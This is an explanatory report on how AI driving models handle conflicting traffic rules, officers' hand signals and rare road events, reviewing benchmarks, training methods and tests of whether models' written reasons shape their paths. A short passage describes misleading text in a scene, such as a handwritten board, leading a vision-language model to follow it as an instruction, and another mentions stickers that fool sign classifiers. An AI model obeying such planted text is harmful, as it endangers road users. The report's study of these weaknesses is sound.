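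UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, defines a careful driver in measurable terms. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that another car is cutting in dangerously and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. The automated system must avoid the crashes that this driver could avoid. Broader UN rules for automated driving, which negotiators agreed in draft in January 2026, rely more on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A formula for reaction time is much easier to write than one for how long a careful driver keeps obeying an officer who has disappeared behind a bus.

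The United States has no federal test of how well a self-driving car drives, and in practice American authorities mostly judge the driving after something has gone wrong. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA intervenes when it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, while states grant permits and enforce their own traffic laws. In Austin, a ticket for passing a school bus goes to the vehicle's registered owner, so Waymo receives its tickets by post.

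The choice of human driver for comparison matters far more for signals than for crashes. The NTSB found that five human drivers passed the stopped bus on East Oltorf Street, as the Waymo did. The Waymo compares rather well with those five, but a careful and competent driver would have waited until the stop arms folded back.

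## Experiments on whether AI models can read gestures and settle conflicting rules

Some conflicts between signals are too rare to study from road records, but researchers can present a model with thousands of them in a day of experiments. Most experiments so far have tested general-purpose vision-language models rather than robotaxi software. The results are still relevant because Waymo uses a model of this kind for unusual scenes.

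### From a single rule to a conflict

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about traffic law at five levels of difficulty. The rules came from the official driving manuals and traffic codes of the United States, China, Britain, Japan and Australia, and the researchers split them until each rule linked one situation to one action. The full set has about 70,000 questions.

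A language model labelled each rule with the action it concerns, such as overtaking, and with whether it obliges, forbids or permits that action. It also labelled the rule's trigger as either something fixed, such as a sign, or the behaviour of other road users. The researchers then paired rules that concern the same action. If one rule obliges the driver to do what the other forbids, the pair conflicts and belongs to level 5. Speed rules conflict when no speed satisfies both, as with a minimum of 110 km/h on an expressway and a maximum of 30 km/h in thick fog. All other pairs count as compatible and make up levels 2 to 4.

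By this definition, a green light that permits a turn and a sign that forbids it are compatible, because a driver who doesn't turn breaks neither rule. But an officer's wave through a red light could be permission or an order, and it would conflict with the light only if it were an order.

Software turned each rule or pair of rules into a written scene, then animated it in the driving simulator CARLA. The models received four frames from the car's front camera, a question such as what the driver should do, and four possible answers, one of them correct.

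The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 pro, correctly answered 86.9% of the single-rule questions but only 44.2% of those with conflicting rules. Thirty human drivers answered 100 random questions from each level and got more than 98% right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-5 pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers also trained on the questions.

| Level | Rules in the scene | GPT-5 pro, images | GPT-5 pro, text only | Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | Qwen3-VL-8B, after training |
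|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule | 86.9 | 89.2 | 72.5 | 90.3 |
| 2 | Two with fixed triggers | 83.7 | 87.0 | 66.6 | 89.8 |
| 3 | Two about other road users | 72.1 | 77.5 | 63.8 | 83.7 |
| 4 | One of each | 69.8 | 75.8 | 55.4 | 78.7 |
| 5 | Two that conflict | 44.2 | 47.4 | 35.0 | 60.2 |

*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) describes an earlier test that covers single rules in more detail. The test has 26,000 text questions based on the driver's handbooks of all 50 American states and Washington, DC, and 448,000 questions about images containing 220 types of sign. Models did well on basic rules but much worse on right of way at complicated junctions, variations of signs, and exact numbers such as speed limits and distances. Training on the questions improved every model, but exact numbers remained difficult.

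### What a score of 44% means

With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. GPT-5 pro scored 44.2% on conflicts, which makes *k* about 26%, compared with 83% for single rules. The smallest Qwen3-VL model scored 25.1% on conflicts, about what guessing would give.

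This correction assumes that a model that can't work out the answer picks each option equally often, which may not be true for these questions. In scenes with five rules, Llama 3.2 got only 8.7% of the conflicts right, far below chance. Unless it often failed to give a usable answer, it must have favoured the wrong options. The questions may well have been designed to have this effect, because the instructions for writing them called for correct answers that were "counterintuitive but reasonable" and not always the safest choice. If a model that couldn't work out the answer picked the right option only 10% of the time, GPT-5 pro's score would mean that it worked out 38% of the answers, which is still a poor result for a driver.

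Trouble recognising what the images show explains little of this. Ma and colleagues repeated the test with a written description in place of the images, so the models no longer had to recognise anything. The best conflict score rose only from 44.2% to 47.4%. The gap between GPT-5 pro and the human drivers is about 54 points, and removing the images closed 3 of them, or 6%. Text helped slightly more at level 4, where it added 6 points. A better camera would help a car that cannot make out the signals, but it would leave most of the difficulty in these conflicts.

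### Training on the questions

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned five of the models by continuing their training on 80% of the questions, and tested them on the rest. On conflicts, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 35.0% to 60.2%, 16 points above GPT-5 pro, a far larger model that had not been fine-tuned on these questions. Part of the gain came from instructing the model to reason step by step and giving it relevant passages that software had looked up in the rule books. These two aids alone had raised its score to 40.9%.

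A sceptic about rules and examples could readily accept this result, because the researchers did not test the models on types of conflict kept out of training. The training set included every rule and, presumably, most types of conflict.

Comparing models without special training is a rough substitute for such a test. In the Qwen3-VL family, the conflict score rises with size, from 25.1% at 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 35.0% at 8 billion and 39.9% at 32 billion. More general capability seems to help with conflicts, which counts against the sceptic. But it helps less than it does with simple questions about single rules, where errors fell by 44% between the smallest and largest models, compared with 20% for conflicts.

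Adding rules to a scene lowered every model's score. On conflicting rules, GPT-5 pro scored 44.2% with two rules, 42.2% with three, 37.3% with four and 34.8% with five. On compatible rules with fixed triggers, its score fell from 83.7% with two rules to 61.3% with five.

Small errors on individual rules add up, and that alone may account for most of the second fall, though Ma and colleagues take the results as a sign that models struggle to combine rules. A model that handles each rule correctly 91.5% of the time, regardless of what else is in the scene, would get two rules right 84% of the time (0.915²) and five rules right 64% of the time (0.915⁵), which is close to what GPT-5 pro did. For compatible rules about other road users, GPT-5 pro's score fell less than this calculation would predict.

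### An answer key with a fixed order

The best models from four developers all scored between 41.9% and 44.2% on conflicting rules. Models with such different origins may have scored so similarly because they all lack the same piece of information, and there is an obvious candidate for what is missing.

The correct answer to a conflict question comes from a fixed order of priority:

1. the safety of pedestrians
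2. making way for emergency vehicles
3. commands from people directing traffic
4. traffic lights
5. signs
6. road markings
7. right of way between road users
8. defensive driving
9. exceptions for emergencies

Ma and colleagues cite two Chinese traffic laws as the source of this order, but they apply it to all five countries. It ranks signs above markings, for example, although the Vienna Convention doesn't rank the two. A model could know British traffic law thoroughly and still not know this order, and the researchers did not show it to the models they tested. The 60.2% after training may therefore partly reflect the model inferring the order from thousands of answers, which is useful but different from learning to judge which rule matters.

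The way the researchers checked the questions supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions. It, GPT-5 pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro then reviewed each one alongside the intended answer and an explanation, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three approved. Yet the same models picked the intended answers less than half of the time when they had to find them on their own. Approving an answer is easier than finding one, but the explanation may also have supplied a premise that was missing from the question.

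The best argument on the other side is that 30 ordinary drivers agreed with the key more than 98% of the time. If they hadn't seen the order, it must be close to common sense, and a model that doesn't share it has a real gap. If someone had explained the order to them first, their score shows only that people can apply a list. Ma and colleagues do not say whether the drivers knew the order. Printing the order above the question and running the same models again would be a simple way to find out how much it matters.

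The conflict questions are also harder because their scenes are ambiguous. Question writers were told to make these scenes borderline, so that they do not fully satisfy any single rule, but the instructions for the other levels did not include this. The drop from level 4 to level 5 therefore can't be attributed to conflict alone, though the mix makes the test more realistic because real junctions also combine conflicting and ambiguous signals.

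People's 98% score is a bit surprising because the questions were deliberately borderline, and especially because the answer key may contain mistakes. In one published example, an ambulance approaches from behind and the key marks "maintain the current speed" as correct, but the accompanying explanation is that the driver should pull over. That may be an isolated slip, but people checked only 5% of the questions that the three models had accepted.

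### Gestures on video

DriveCombo states its rules in words, but the woman in the dark jacket signals with her arm. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) introduces two small video collections of traffic gestures. The acted collection has eight clips of one person in front of a white wall, a metre or two from the camera, making gestures like "stop", "reverse", "follow" and "hail". In two of the clips, the actor tells the car to stop while waving other traffic on. The other collection has 18 videos that a Tesla's cameras recorded around a town during a bicycle race, with real police officers directing traffic. The researchers released these videos without labels and scored the models only on the acted clips, where the gestures are much easier to read than at a busy junction.

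The main task was to assign each gesture to one of nine classes. Bossen and colleagues report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most examples of a class and rarely mislabels other gestures as that class. VideoLLaMA2 scored 0.14, Qwen2 0.17 and VideoLLaMA3 0.39, while descriptions by human experts scored 0.70.

The two weakest models barely distinguished between the gestures. Qwen2 answered "stop" 56 times out of 62 and "hail" six times. VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" 53 times, so a robotaxi that relied on it would have treated nearly everyone who gestured as a customer.

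The human score is low too, probably because each sample was only eight frames long. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second, and a wave seen that briefly is hard to identify. But the models also made mistakes with longer clips. In one clip, the actor pushes both palms back and forth to make a car reverse. Given the whole clip, VideoLLaMA2 still described this as a stop gesture, and Qwen2 described it as possibly a hello or goodbye.

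Bossen and colleagues also compared the models' written descriptions with a reference description. Experts' descriptions scored 0.54 for similarity and the models' scored between 0.44 and 0.50, so the measure barely separates good descriptions from bad ones. In a third test, a volunteer acted out the descriptions and software compared the poses with the original video, but the researchers tried this with only one gesture.

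Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, used real street scenes to study why a model gets gestures wrong. In a public collection of 346 short videos of pedestrians meeting cars, only 23 contained a deliberate gesture towards the car, which suggests that ordinary footage gives a model few examples to learn from. In January 2025 they showed these 23 videos, as sequences of still frames, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked whether anyone was gesturing at the vehicle. It was wrong or unsure about 21.

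In 16 of those 21 videos, the gesture was small and quick, such as a hand raised to the waist or a brief nod. One researcher could not find one supposed nod even after watching the video repeatedly. The other five gestures, including a hand raised above the shoulder, were easier to see. GPT-4o was also wrong or unsure about 26 of 46 videos without any gesture, often because someone looked at the car or was crossing in front of it.

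Tran and colleagues meant this as a diagnosis, and the figures would be a poor estimate of how well a robotaxi responds to police, because an officer who wants to stop a lorry makes large movements and repeats them. The more useful finding is that the surroundings influenced the model in both directions. Pedestrians already have priority at a marked crossing, so a gesture there seems unnecessary, and the model's explanations suggest that it may overlook one for that reason. Those explanations are weak evidence because a model can give a plausible reason that had no part in its answer.

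Researchers have very few recordings of police gestures to train or test on. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists just one public dataset, with 21 videos in which people imitate eight Chinese police signals, some of them indoors. Bossen and colleagues mention another, with 250 sequences, but it records only the positions of the body's joints, so a model trained on it couldn't learn from uniforms, police cars or the traffic waiting on the cross street.

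Sound might supply some of the missing evidence. In *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026) return to the gesture videos and argue that cars should also listen for whistles, sirens and shouts. A whistle blast as someone raises an arm makes it much more likely that the person is directing traffic, and a car can pick up the sound even when a bus blocks the view. The researchers present this as a pilot idea.

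### Recognising a gesture and choosing a response

A model that names a gesture correctly may still choose the wrong response to it. In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) tested recognition and response separately. They paired each of 600 photographs of six hand gestures, including an open palm and a thumbs-up, with eight descriptions of a setting, from a construction site with a moving crane to a living room. For each of the 4,800 combinations, a model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop at once, take more care, get help, do nothing special, or check because the evidence is insufficient.

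GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. A program that ignores the photograph and always gives the most common correct response for the setting would score 58.3%. GPT-4o did make some use of the photographs, because it scored 52.6 to the program's 37.3 on a measure that gives rare responses the same weight as common ones. But the gap between naming gestures and responding to them is a reason to be cautious about any test in which a model only has to name what it sees.

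Kim and colleagues then told the models in words which gesture the person was making. Accuracy rose by at most 3.2 points, almost the same as the gain from replacing DriveCombo's images with text. In both studies, the models' errors came mostly from misjudging what the signal required in that situation.

DriveCombo has no option for expressing doubt, so SafeGesture also tests that part of judgement better. Checking was the right response in 1,200 of the 4,800 cases. GPT-4o chose it 1,276 times, though not always in the right cases. Of the other four models, one chose it 16 times and the rest never did. A car relying on one of those four would hardly ever call remote assistance about an unclear gesture. In 20.4% of all cases, GPT-4o recognised the gesture correctly but missed a need to intervene. In another 2.9%, it recognised the gesture correctly but raised a false alarm.

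Only two of the eight settings are roads. The five models averaged 35.4% when the person stood in a lane with moving traffic, and 28.8% at a crossing where one vehicle had stopped. A small group of academics decided the correct answer for each of the 48 pairings of gesture and setting, and some of their answers are debatable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph cannot show whether the stopped vehicle is about to pull away.

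### Complicated signs and altered ones

Some signs carry several rules. One Chinese sign bans all lorries from a street between 6:00 and 22:00, and only those of 1.5 tonnes or more at night. In *SignReasoner*, Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026) showed that sign to the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which merged the two rules. They collected 195 complicated signs and asked models to describe them, marking an answer as correct only if it covered every element. The best model got 68.0% right. Typical mistakes were miscounting the arrows on a lane sign or attaching a ban on U-turns to the wrong lane.

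To remedy this, they taught the models a kind of grammar for signs. They divided each sign into blocks that give directions, describe lanes, announce roadworks or state other notices, and trained the models to fill in a form for each block. Training on only 726 signs this way raised Pangu-MM-7B's score from 54.1% to 80.0% on descriptions and from 43.0% to 84.1% on the forms. Training on 5,000 ordinary descriptions had raised its description score to only 70.9% and left its form score unchanged.

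This gives hope that machines can learn how the parts of a signal fit together. A model that has learned what a time restriction does should be able to read one on a sign it has never seen. Wang and colleagues believe their models do this, but they don't report separate scores for layouts missing from the training set. They also used only Chinese signs, cropped from the surrounding scene, so the models never had to work out which road or lane a sign governed.

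Models tend to do worse at that step. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models 12,000 questions about 5,000 real scenes. GPT-4o scored 69.1 out of 100 for reading lights, signs and markings, but 41.3 for relating them to lanes and to each other. The two scores use different weightings, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Telling models the colour of each light and the type of each lane improved their matching of lights to lanes by about 10%, but accuracy was still roughly 60%. The models evidently had difficulty with the layout of the junction as well as with the lights.

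People can also alter signs on purpose. Since the late 2010s, researchers have repeatedly shown that a few well-placed stickers can make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a different sign, even though a human driver would still stop. Most of these experiments test a single classifier. Fooling a whole robotaxi is harder because it gets several views of the sign as it approaches and usually has a map that shows a stop sign at that corner.

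Vision-language models have a newer weakness because they read any words in the picture. Misleading text in a scene can change a model's answer, and in the worst case the model follows the text as an instruction. A driver who sees a handwritten board saying that the red light no longer applies will wonder who put it there. A model needs to judge whether the writer had any authority over traffic, just as it does with the woman in the junction, because better reading does not protect it against such a board.

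### From an answer to a manoeuvre

Driving is much harder than choosing "slow down and give way" from a list with no time limit. The car has to work out the sensible actions itself, then turn its decision into a path while the scene changes.

Ma and colleagues began to test this by converting some of their scenes into 15 short simulated routes. Two planning models from 2023, UniAD and VAD, each completed two of the 15. But they had completed only about one in six routes on a standard benchmark, so the result reflects the planners' general weakness more than the difficulty of conflicting rules. In another experiment, training on DriveCombo's questions brought two models' planned paths 17% closer to the paths that human drivers had taken. The training evidently affected the models' planning as well as their multiple-choice answers, although closeness to human paths doesn't show whether a planned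 path obeys the signals.

All the models in these studies are also old by the field's standards. Kim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the newest models in DriveCombo date from the second half of 2025. Their developers have since released considerably stronger ones. Scores rose with model size in the Qwen3-VL family, so a current model would probably score higher than 44.2% on conflicts. A much higher score would still need careful interpretation, because a newer model may have been trained on the published examples or the priority order itself.

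None of these experiments reproduces the failure behind Waymo's hand-signal recall, in which a car stopped for an officer and then moved off after losing sight of the officer. Photographs and quarter-second clips cannot test whether a model retains an order. The videos from the bicycle race might, since some run for two minutes and show several officers, but somebody would first have to label when each order begins, whom it addresses and what ends it.

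## Training driving models to reason about rare situations

Most of the models in those experiments had not been trained to drive. Companies that build driving models expect better results from training on more and better driving examples. They first train the model to imitate human drivers, then use reinforcement learning. Some recent systems also generate a written reason before choosing a path. Fine-tuning on DriveCombo's questions improved a small model's answers about conflicting rules, but a driving model also has to turn its answer into a path.

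### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a model to predict what the driver does next at each moment of a recording. The model receives the camera images and the car's recent motion, and assigns a probability to each action the driver might take. The penalty for each prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the driver's actual action, which is called cross-entropy loss. If that probability was 99%, the penalty is 0.01, and if it was 0.1%, the penalty is 6.9. Training adjusts the network in small steps to lower the average penalty over all the recordings.

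Suppose a dataset contains recordings of a million five-mile trips, each with four red lights. If a car meets an officer directing traffic once every 5,000 miles, and one in five of those officers waves it through a red light, the recordings contain about 4 million red lights where the driver stopped and 200 where an officer waved the driver through.

A model that has learned only to stop on red might assign "stop" a probability of 99% at the ordinary lights and "go" a probability of 0.1% in front of the officers. Its penalties would total about 40,200 for the ordinary lights and 1,400 for the officers. Raising its confidence at the ordinary lights to 99.1% would cut the penalties by about 4,000, nearly three times as much as getting all 200 officer cases right. Training can improve both, but it has far more examples of ordinary lights.

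The 200 crossings also differ. Some happen at night, and in some a van half hides the officer. If one in fifty also involves cones that lead across the lane lines, the model has four examples of that combination. Bad examples may outnumber the good ones. If drivers jump one red light in a thousand, the recordings contain 4,000 crossings with no officer. A filter that discards every crossing on red would remove those, but also the 200 needed for training.

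Even a perfect recording doesn't show why the driver acted. When an officer waves traffic through, the car in front usually moves, the cross traffic has stopped, and somebody behind may be hooting. If the car in front went first in 150 of the 200 recordings, the rule "follow the car in front" fits three quarters of them, but it is a bad rule for ordinary red lights.

The car's own motion can mislead a model in a similar way. A car that waits 30 seconds at a light, recorded ten times a second, yields 300 examples, and in 299 of them the right action is to stay stopped. A model can therefore score well by continuing the car's current motion, yet fail to move off when it should. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies the release of an open driving model, treats this "copycat problem" as one of two key difficulties in training.

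The obvious remedy is to collect more driving data and pick out the rare events. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model whose data came from 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities. At an average of 25 mph, that is 2 million miles, which on the assumptions above would include 80 officers waving a car through a red light. KE:SAI thinks NVIDIA probably selected those hours from more than a million, which would include about 1,000 such officers. The selection helps only if a person or program recognises the officers.

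Waymo's published End-to-End Driving Dataset contains about 4,000 short recordings of such events, which occur in less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Human raters graded alternative paths for these scenes, so a model can get credit for a sensible path that the recorded driver did not take. This matters at the junction with the officer, where creeping forward and waiting another second may both be fine.

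### Practising for rewards

Reinforcement learning trains the model with a score instead of a recorded answer. The model chooses a path in a simulator, which moves the car along it and draws what the cameras would now see. The model then chooses again. After perhaps 20 seconds, the simulator adds up rewards for progress and penalties for collisions or broken rules. Training then makes the choices that led to high totals more likely.

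A simulator lets the model practise recovering from its own errors. If it drifts half a metre to the left, it has to recover from there, whereas a recording contains only the positions the human driver reached.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version of the method, scores several attempts by the model at the same scene and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the officer waves, and the model gets 10 points for crossing after a check for pedestrians, 4 for crossing without the check, 2 for staying put and 0 for swerving round the officer. The average is 4, so the careful crossing gets +6 and becomes more likely, while staying put gets −2 and becomes less likely.

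The method can only strengthen actions the model tries. If a model has a 0.1% chance of choosing "go", fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts will include a crossing. Developers therefore usually start with imitation, and some evidence suggests that the order matters. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, Chen, Jia and Zhong (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about driving. It got 64.5% right after GRPO alone and 79.1% when it learned from examples before GRPO.

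Engineers also have to write the reward, and for ambiguous signals much of the judgement goes into writing it. If the reward penalises every crossing on red, the model learns to ignore officers who wave the car through. Engineers can fix this in a simulator by marking the wave as permission, since they put the officer there themselves. But the simulated officer waves only in the way they imagined, and the model gets no practice in telling an officer from a passer-by unless they also include people who wave but have no authority.

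### Writing a reason before choosing a path

With a vision-language-action model, developers can add the missing reasons for driving decisions to the training data. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is the best-documented example. An Alpamayo model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short statement that links a decision to its causes, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." A separate part of the network, the action expert, then produces a path for the next six seconds.

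Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as before for each next word of the text, and a different loss for the path. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes, training mixes the human driver's path *a* with random noise *ε* to get *z* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*, where *t* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real path). The action expert learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise towards the path. On the road, it starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction.

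NVIDIA prepared 700,000 video clips labelled with driving decisions and the reasons for them. Human labellers first watched only the two seconds before a decision and marked anything that might affect it. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence explaining it, citing only things visible beforehand. This kept them from writing, for example, that the car slowed for a child who had not yet appeared. People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of the data, and vision-language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure.

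The labels come closer to recording why the driver acted, although the labeller is also guessing. They may not cover traffic officers well. NVIDIA's rules for choosing clips list 16 kinds of scene, including speed bumps, roadworks and vehicles cutting in, but none in which a person directs traffic. When a car sets off at a traffic light, the rules place the decision half a second before it moves or at the moment the light turns green, whichever is later. If an officer waves the car through on red, the light turns green only after the car has gone, so the labeller would look for a reason at the wrong moment. The rules cover school buses better, since the list of decisions includes stopping for them. Labellers may also add causes of their own, so they could still record an officer's signal.

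The model is also limited by its memory, which covers only the last two seconds. The bus in the earlier example hid the officer for at least 2.4 seconds. By the end of that time, none of the input images would show her. The published design also has no way to carry earlier reasoning forward, so more training on the same design would not enable the car to remember her order.

After imitation training, NVIDIA trained the model using GRPO with three kinds of reward, computed on recorded clips rather than in a simulator. For the first, a large model compares the written reason with the labelled one and scores it from 0 to 5. The second is 1 if simple rules find that the reason and the path describe the same manoeuvre, and 0 if not. The third penalises the path for collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path, and because of this last penalty the model is still partly imitating.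 According to *Alpamayo-R1*, this stage improved the large model's scores for the reasons by 45% and the reasons' consistency with the path by 37%. These gains are unsurprising, since similar scores were used as rewards.

A larger version, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out in August 2026. 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* reports that NVIDIA intends it for robotaxis and lets companies adapt it and use it commercially. Weaknesses in the Alpamayo models could therefore spread to several makers' cars.

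### Tests on recordings and tests in which the car moves

Most published scores come from tests on recorded drives, which the model's actions can't affect. The model predicts a path from the first part of a clip, and the test measures the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took.

On NVIDIA's hard cases, a model trained only on paths was off by 0.994 metres over six seconds, and one that also wrote reasons was off by 0.868. On the more typical clips that came with reasons, the error fell from 0.834 to 0.794 metres. The gain was larger in the hard cases, as one would hope if the reasons help.

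However, these figures are based on the best of six predicted paths. At the officer's junction, a model that predicted three paths that stop and three that cross would score well whatever the driver did, but a car can take only one path. NVIDIA also kept the test regions separate from the training regions, which tests whether the model works in new places. Testing whether it handles new kinds of conflict would require keeping those out of the training data too.

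In a closed-loop test, the model's choices move the car. NVIDIA ran its test in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in 3D so it can show them from positions the original car never reached. In 75 difficult 20-second scenarios, the model that wrote reasons left the road 35% less often than the path-only model and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. With so few scenarios, these percentages could reflect only a few events. For example, if the path-only model had close encounters in eight scenarios, a 25% reduction would mean two fewer.

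The other road users in this test follow their recorded movements whatever the car does. A simulated driver will not brake when the car hesitates, and an officer would not repeat a wave that the car had missed. NVIDIA also leaves out events in which the car has strayed more than four metres from the original path, because the images become unreliable. A car that drove on when it should have stopped would be more than four metres off within a second or so.

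KE:SAI's much simpler model has since scored higher in AlpaSim than the early Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 models. It has 68 million parameters, about 1/150 as many as Alpamayo 1.5, uses only cameras, and trains in less than a day on eight graphics processors. Either writing out reasons does little to improve driving, or AlpaSim contains few scenes that need it. The second explanation seems more likely to me, since avoiding other cars for 20 seconds rarely depends on knowing who has authority over a junction.

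NVIDIA has kept working on the same kind of test. 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声* reports a 48.9% improvement in closed-loop performance for Alpamayo 2 Edge, a version from November 2026. NVIDIA also drove Alpamayo-R1 on city streets, where other people do react. However, a successful demonstration drive will rarely include an officer directing traffic at a red light.

Adding language to a planner does not always improve its paths either. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, fed a vision-language model's summary of each scene into a planner and found that it did not make the paths more accurate on Waymo's dataset of rare events. They suggest that one description of a whole scene lacks the spatial detail a planner needs.

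### Changing the reason and measuring the path

A model that writes "stop for the officer" and then stops may have stopped for some other reason. Researchers can test this by changing only the text and checking whether the model still stops.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much the reasons written by four models affect the paths they produce. They edited each model's written reason and had the model produce a new path from the same images. Some edits reversed the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and others pasted in a reason from a different scene. Because any rewording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked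 the cameras.

The table shows the average change in the path, in metres, for the three models tested on 349 recorded events. The last column counts the unedited cases in which the model wrote "left" or "right" and its path ended on that side.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision reversed | Reason from another scene | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
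| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

Removing the reason moved AutoVLA's path more than changing its meaning did, so the path seems to depend on some text being there but not much on its content. For the fourth model, ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning, but even reversing the decision moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

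This is unsurprising given Alpamayo's design. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* explains that the action expert has access to everything the language part has processed, including the images. A short reason is at most a few dozen units of text, while a single image supplies 160 units in Alpamayo-R1's standard set-up. In the training data, the images and the correct reason nearly always point to the same path, so the action expert can learn to produce that path without using the reason.

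A weak response to false text can be correct. If the text is "the path is clear" but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should rely on the cameras. The Waymo on East Oltorf Street would have done better to give less weight to the word "No" from Michigan. These results are therefore a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the written reasons as explanations than for anyone who only wants the car to drive well.

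The left-and-right comparison makes both Alpamayos look worse, at about the level of chance, but it may be unfair to them. Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended, and many of the Alpamayos' reasons concern a "nudge", which NVIDIA defines as a temporary shift to get round something. A car that nudges right and returns to the middle of its lane may finish slightly to the left, as may one that nudges right on a road that bends left. AutoVLA's high score may come from turns, which are hard to mistake.

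The table also includes a hopeful comparison between a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained only by imitation and Alpamayo-1.5, which adds reinforcement learning to the same architecture. Substituting a reason from another scene moved the path by 0.07 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.48 metres in Alpamayo-1.5. Rewards for consistency may have tied the path more closely to the text, although agreement on left and right did not improve.

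In a further test, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object cited in a model's stated reason, then ran the model again. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, so the text depended on the images. But the path did not always change to match the text. In one scene, removing a stopped truck changed Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while the path stayed about the same.

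*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know which objects matter. At a green light, for example, the light is why the car proceeds, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter if she stepped out, and a parked van is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of 7,285 questions about such differences correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. Models' scores were almost unrelated to how closely their paths matched human driving (a correlation of −0.1). With only 13 models, though, the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction.

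They also replaced the written reasons with ones that called for contradictory manoeuvres. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change, but they tried this on only one scene, so the averages from Manalu and colleagues are better evidence.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Some researchers hope to strengthen the link by training models on counterfactual questions, such as whether a crash would have happened if the van had not pulled out. A driver who can answer that question presumably knows what caused the crash.

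In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five small vision-language models on videos of accidents. Each model described what happened and then chose to stop, slow down or keep its speed. One version of each model also had to write a counterfactual explanation before choosing.

Training on explanations made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on cases where it should stop, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on cases where it should keep its speed. In ordinary videos without an accident, the version trained on explanations chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the version trained without them. Reinforcement learning did not remove this bias toward caution.

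If the explanations had taught the models about causes, hiding the object that caused the accident should change their decisions more often than hiding something irrelevant, as it did for people who took the same test. The Qwen model trained with explanations changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was hidden, and 52% when a patch of background was hidden. This instability may have obscured a small effect of hiding the cause, but it also suggests that the model had learned little about what caused the accident.

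The extra caution can still look like progress on a standard test. Oh and Lee examined paths from another counterfactual dataset. In scenes where the human driver moved at least 0.3 metres sideways, the model without counterfactual training also did so 17.9% of the time, while the model with that training did so only 6.0% of the time. Because most human paths in the dataset are nearly straight, a model that hardly ever swerves will be close to the human path on average, but it will do badly when the road is blocked.

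Oh and Lee's models have at most 7 billion parameters and do not drive, so larger driving models may well respond differently to such training.

### Knowledge from outside driving

The best argument for these models is that they learn from text as well as from driving. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball that rolls into the street. A driver slows down because a child may follow, and a model can learn that connection from ordinary text without a recording of the event. Similarly, a model's training data may include only 80 clips of officers at red lights but thousands of written descriptions of what traffic police do.

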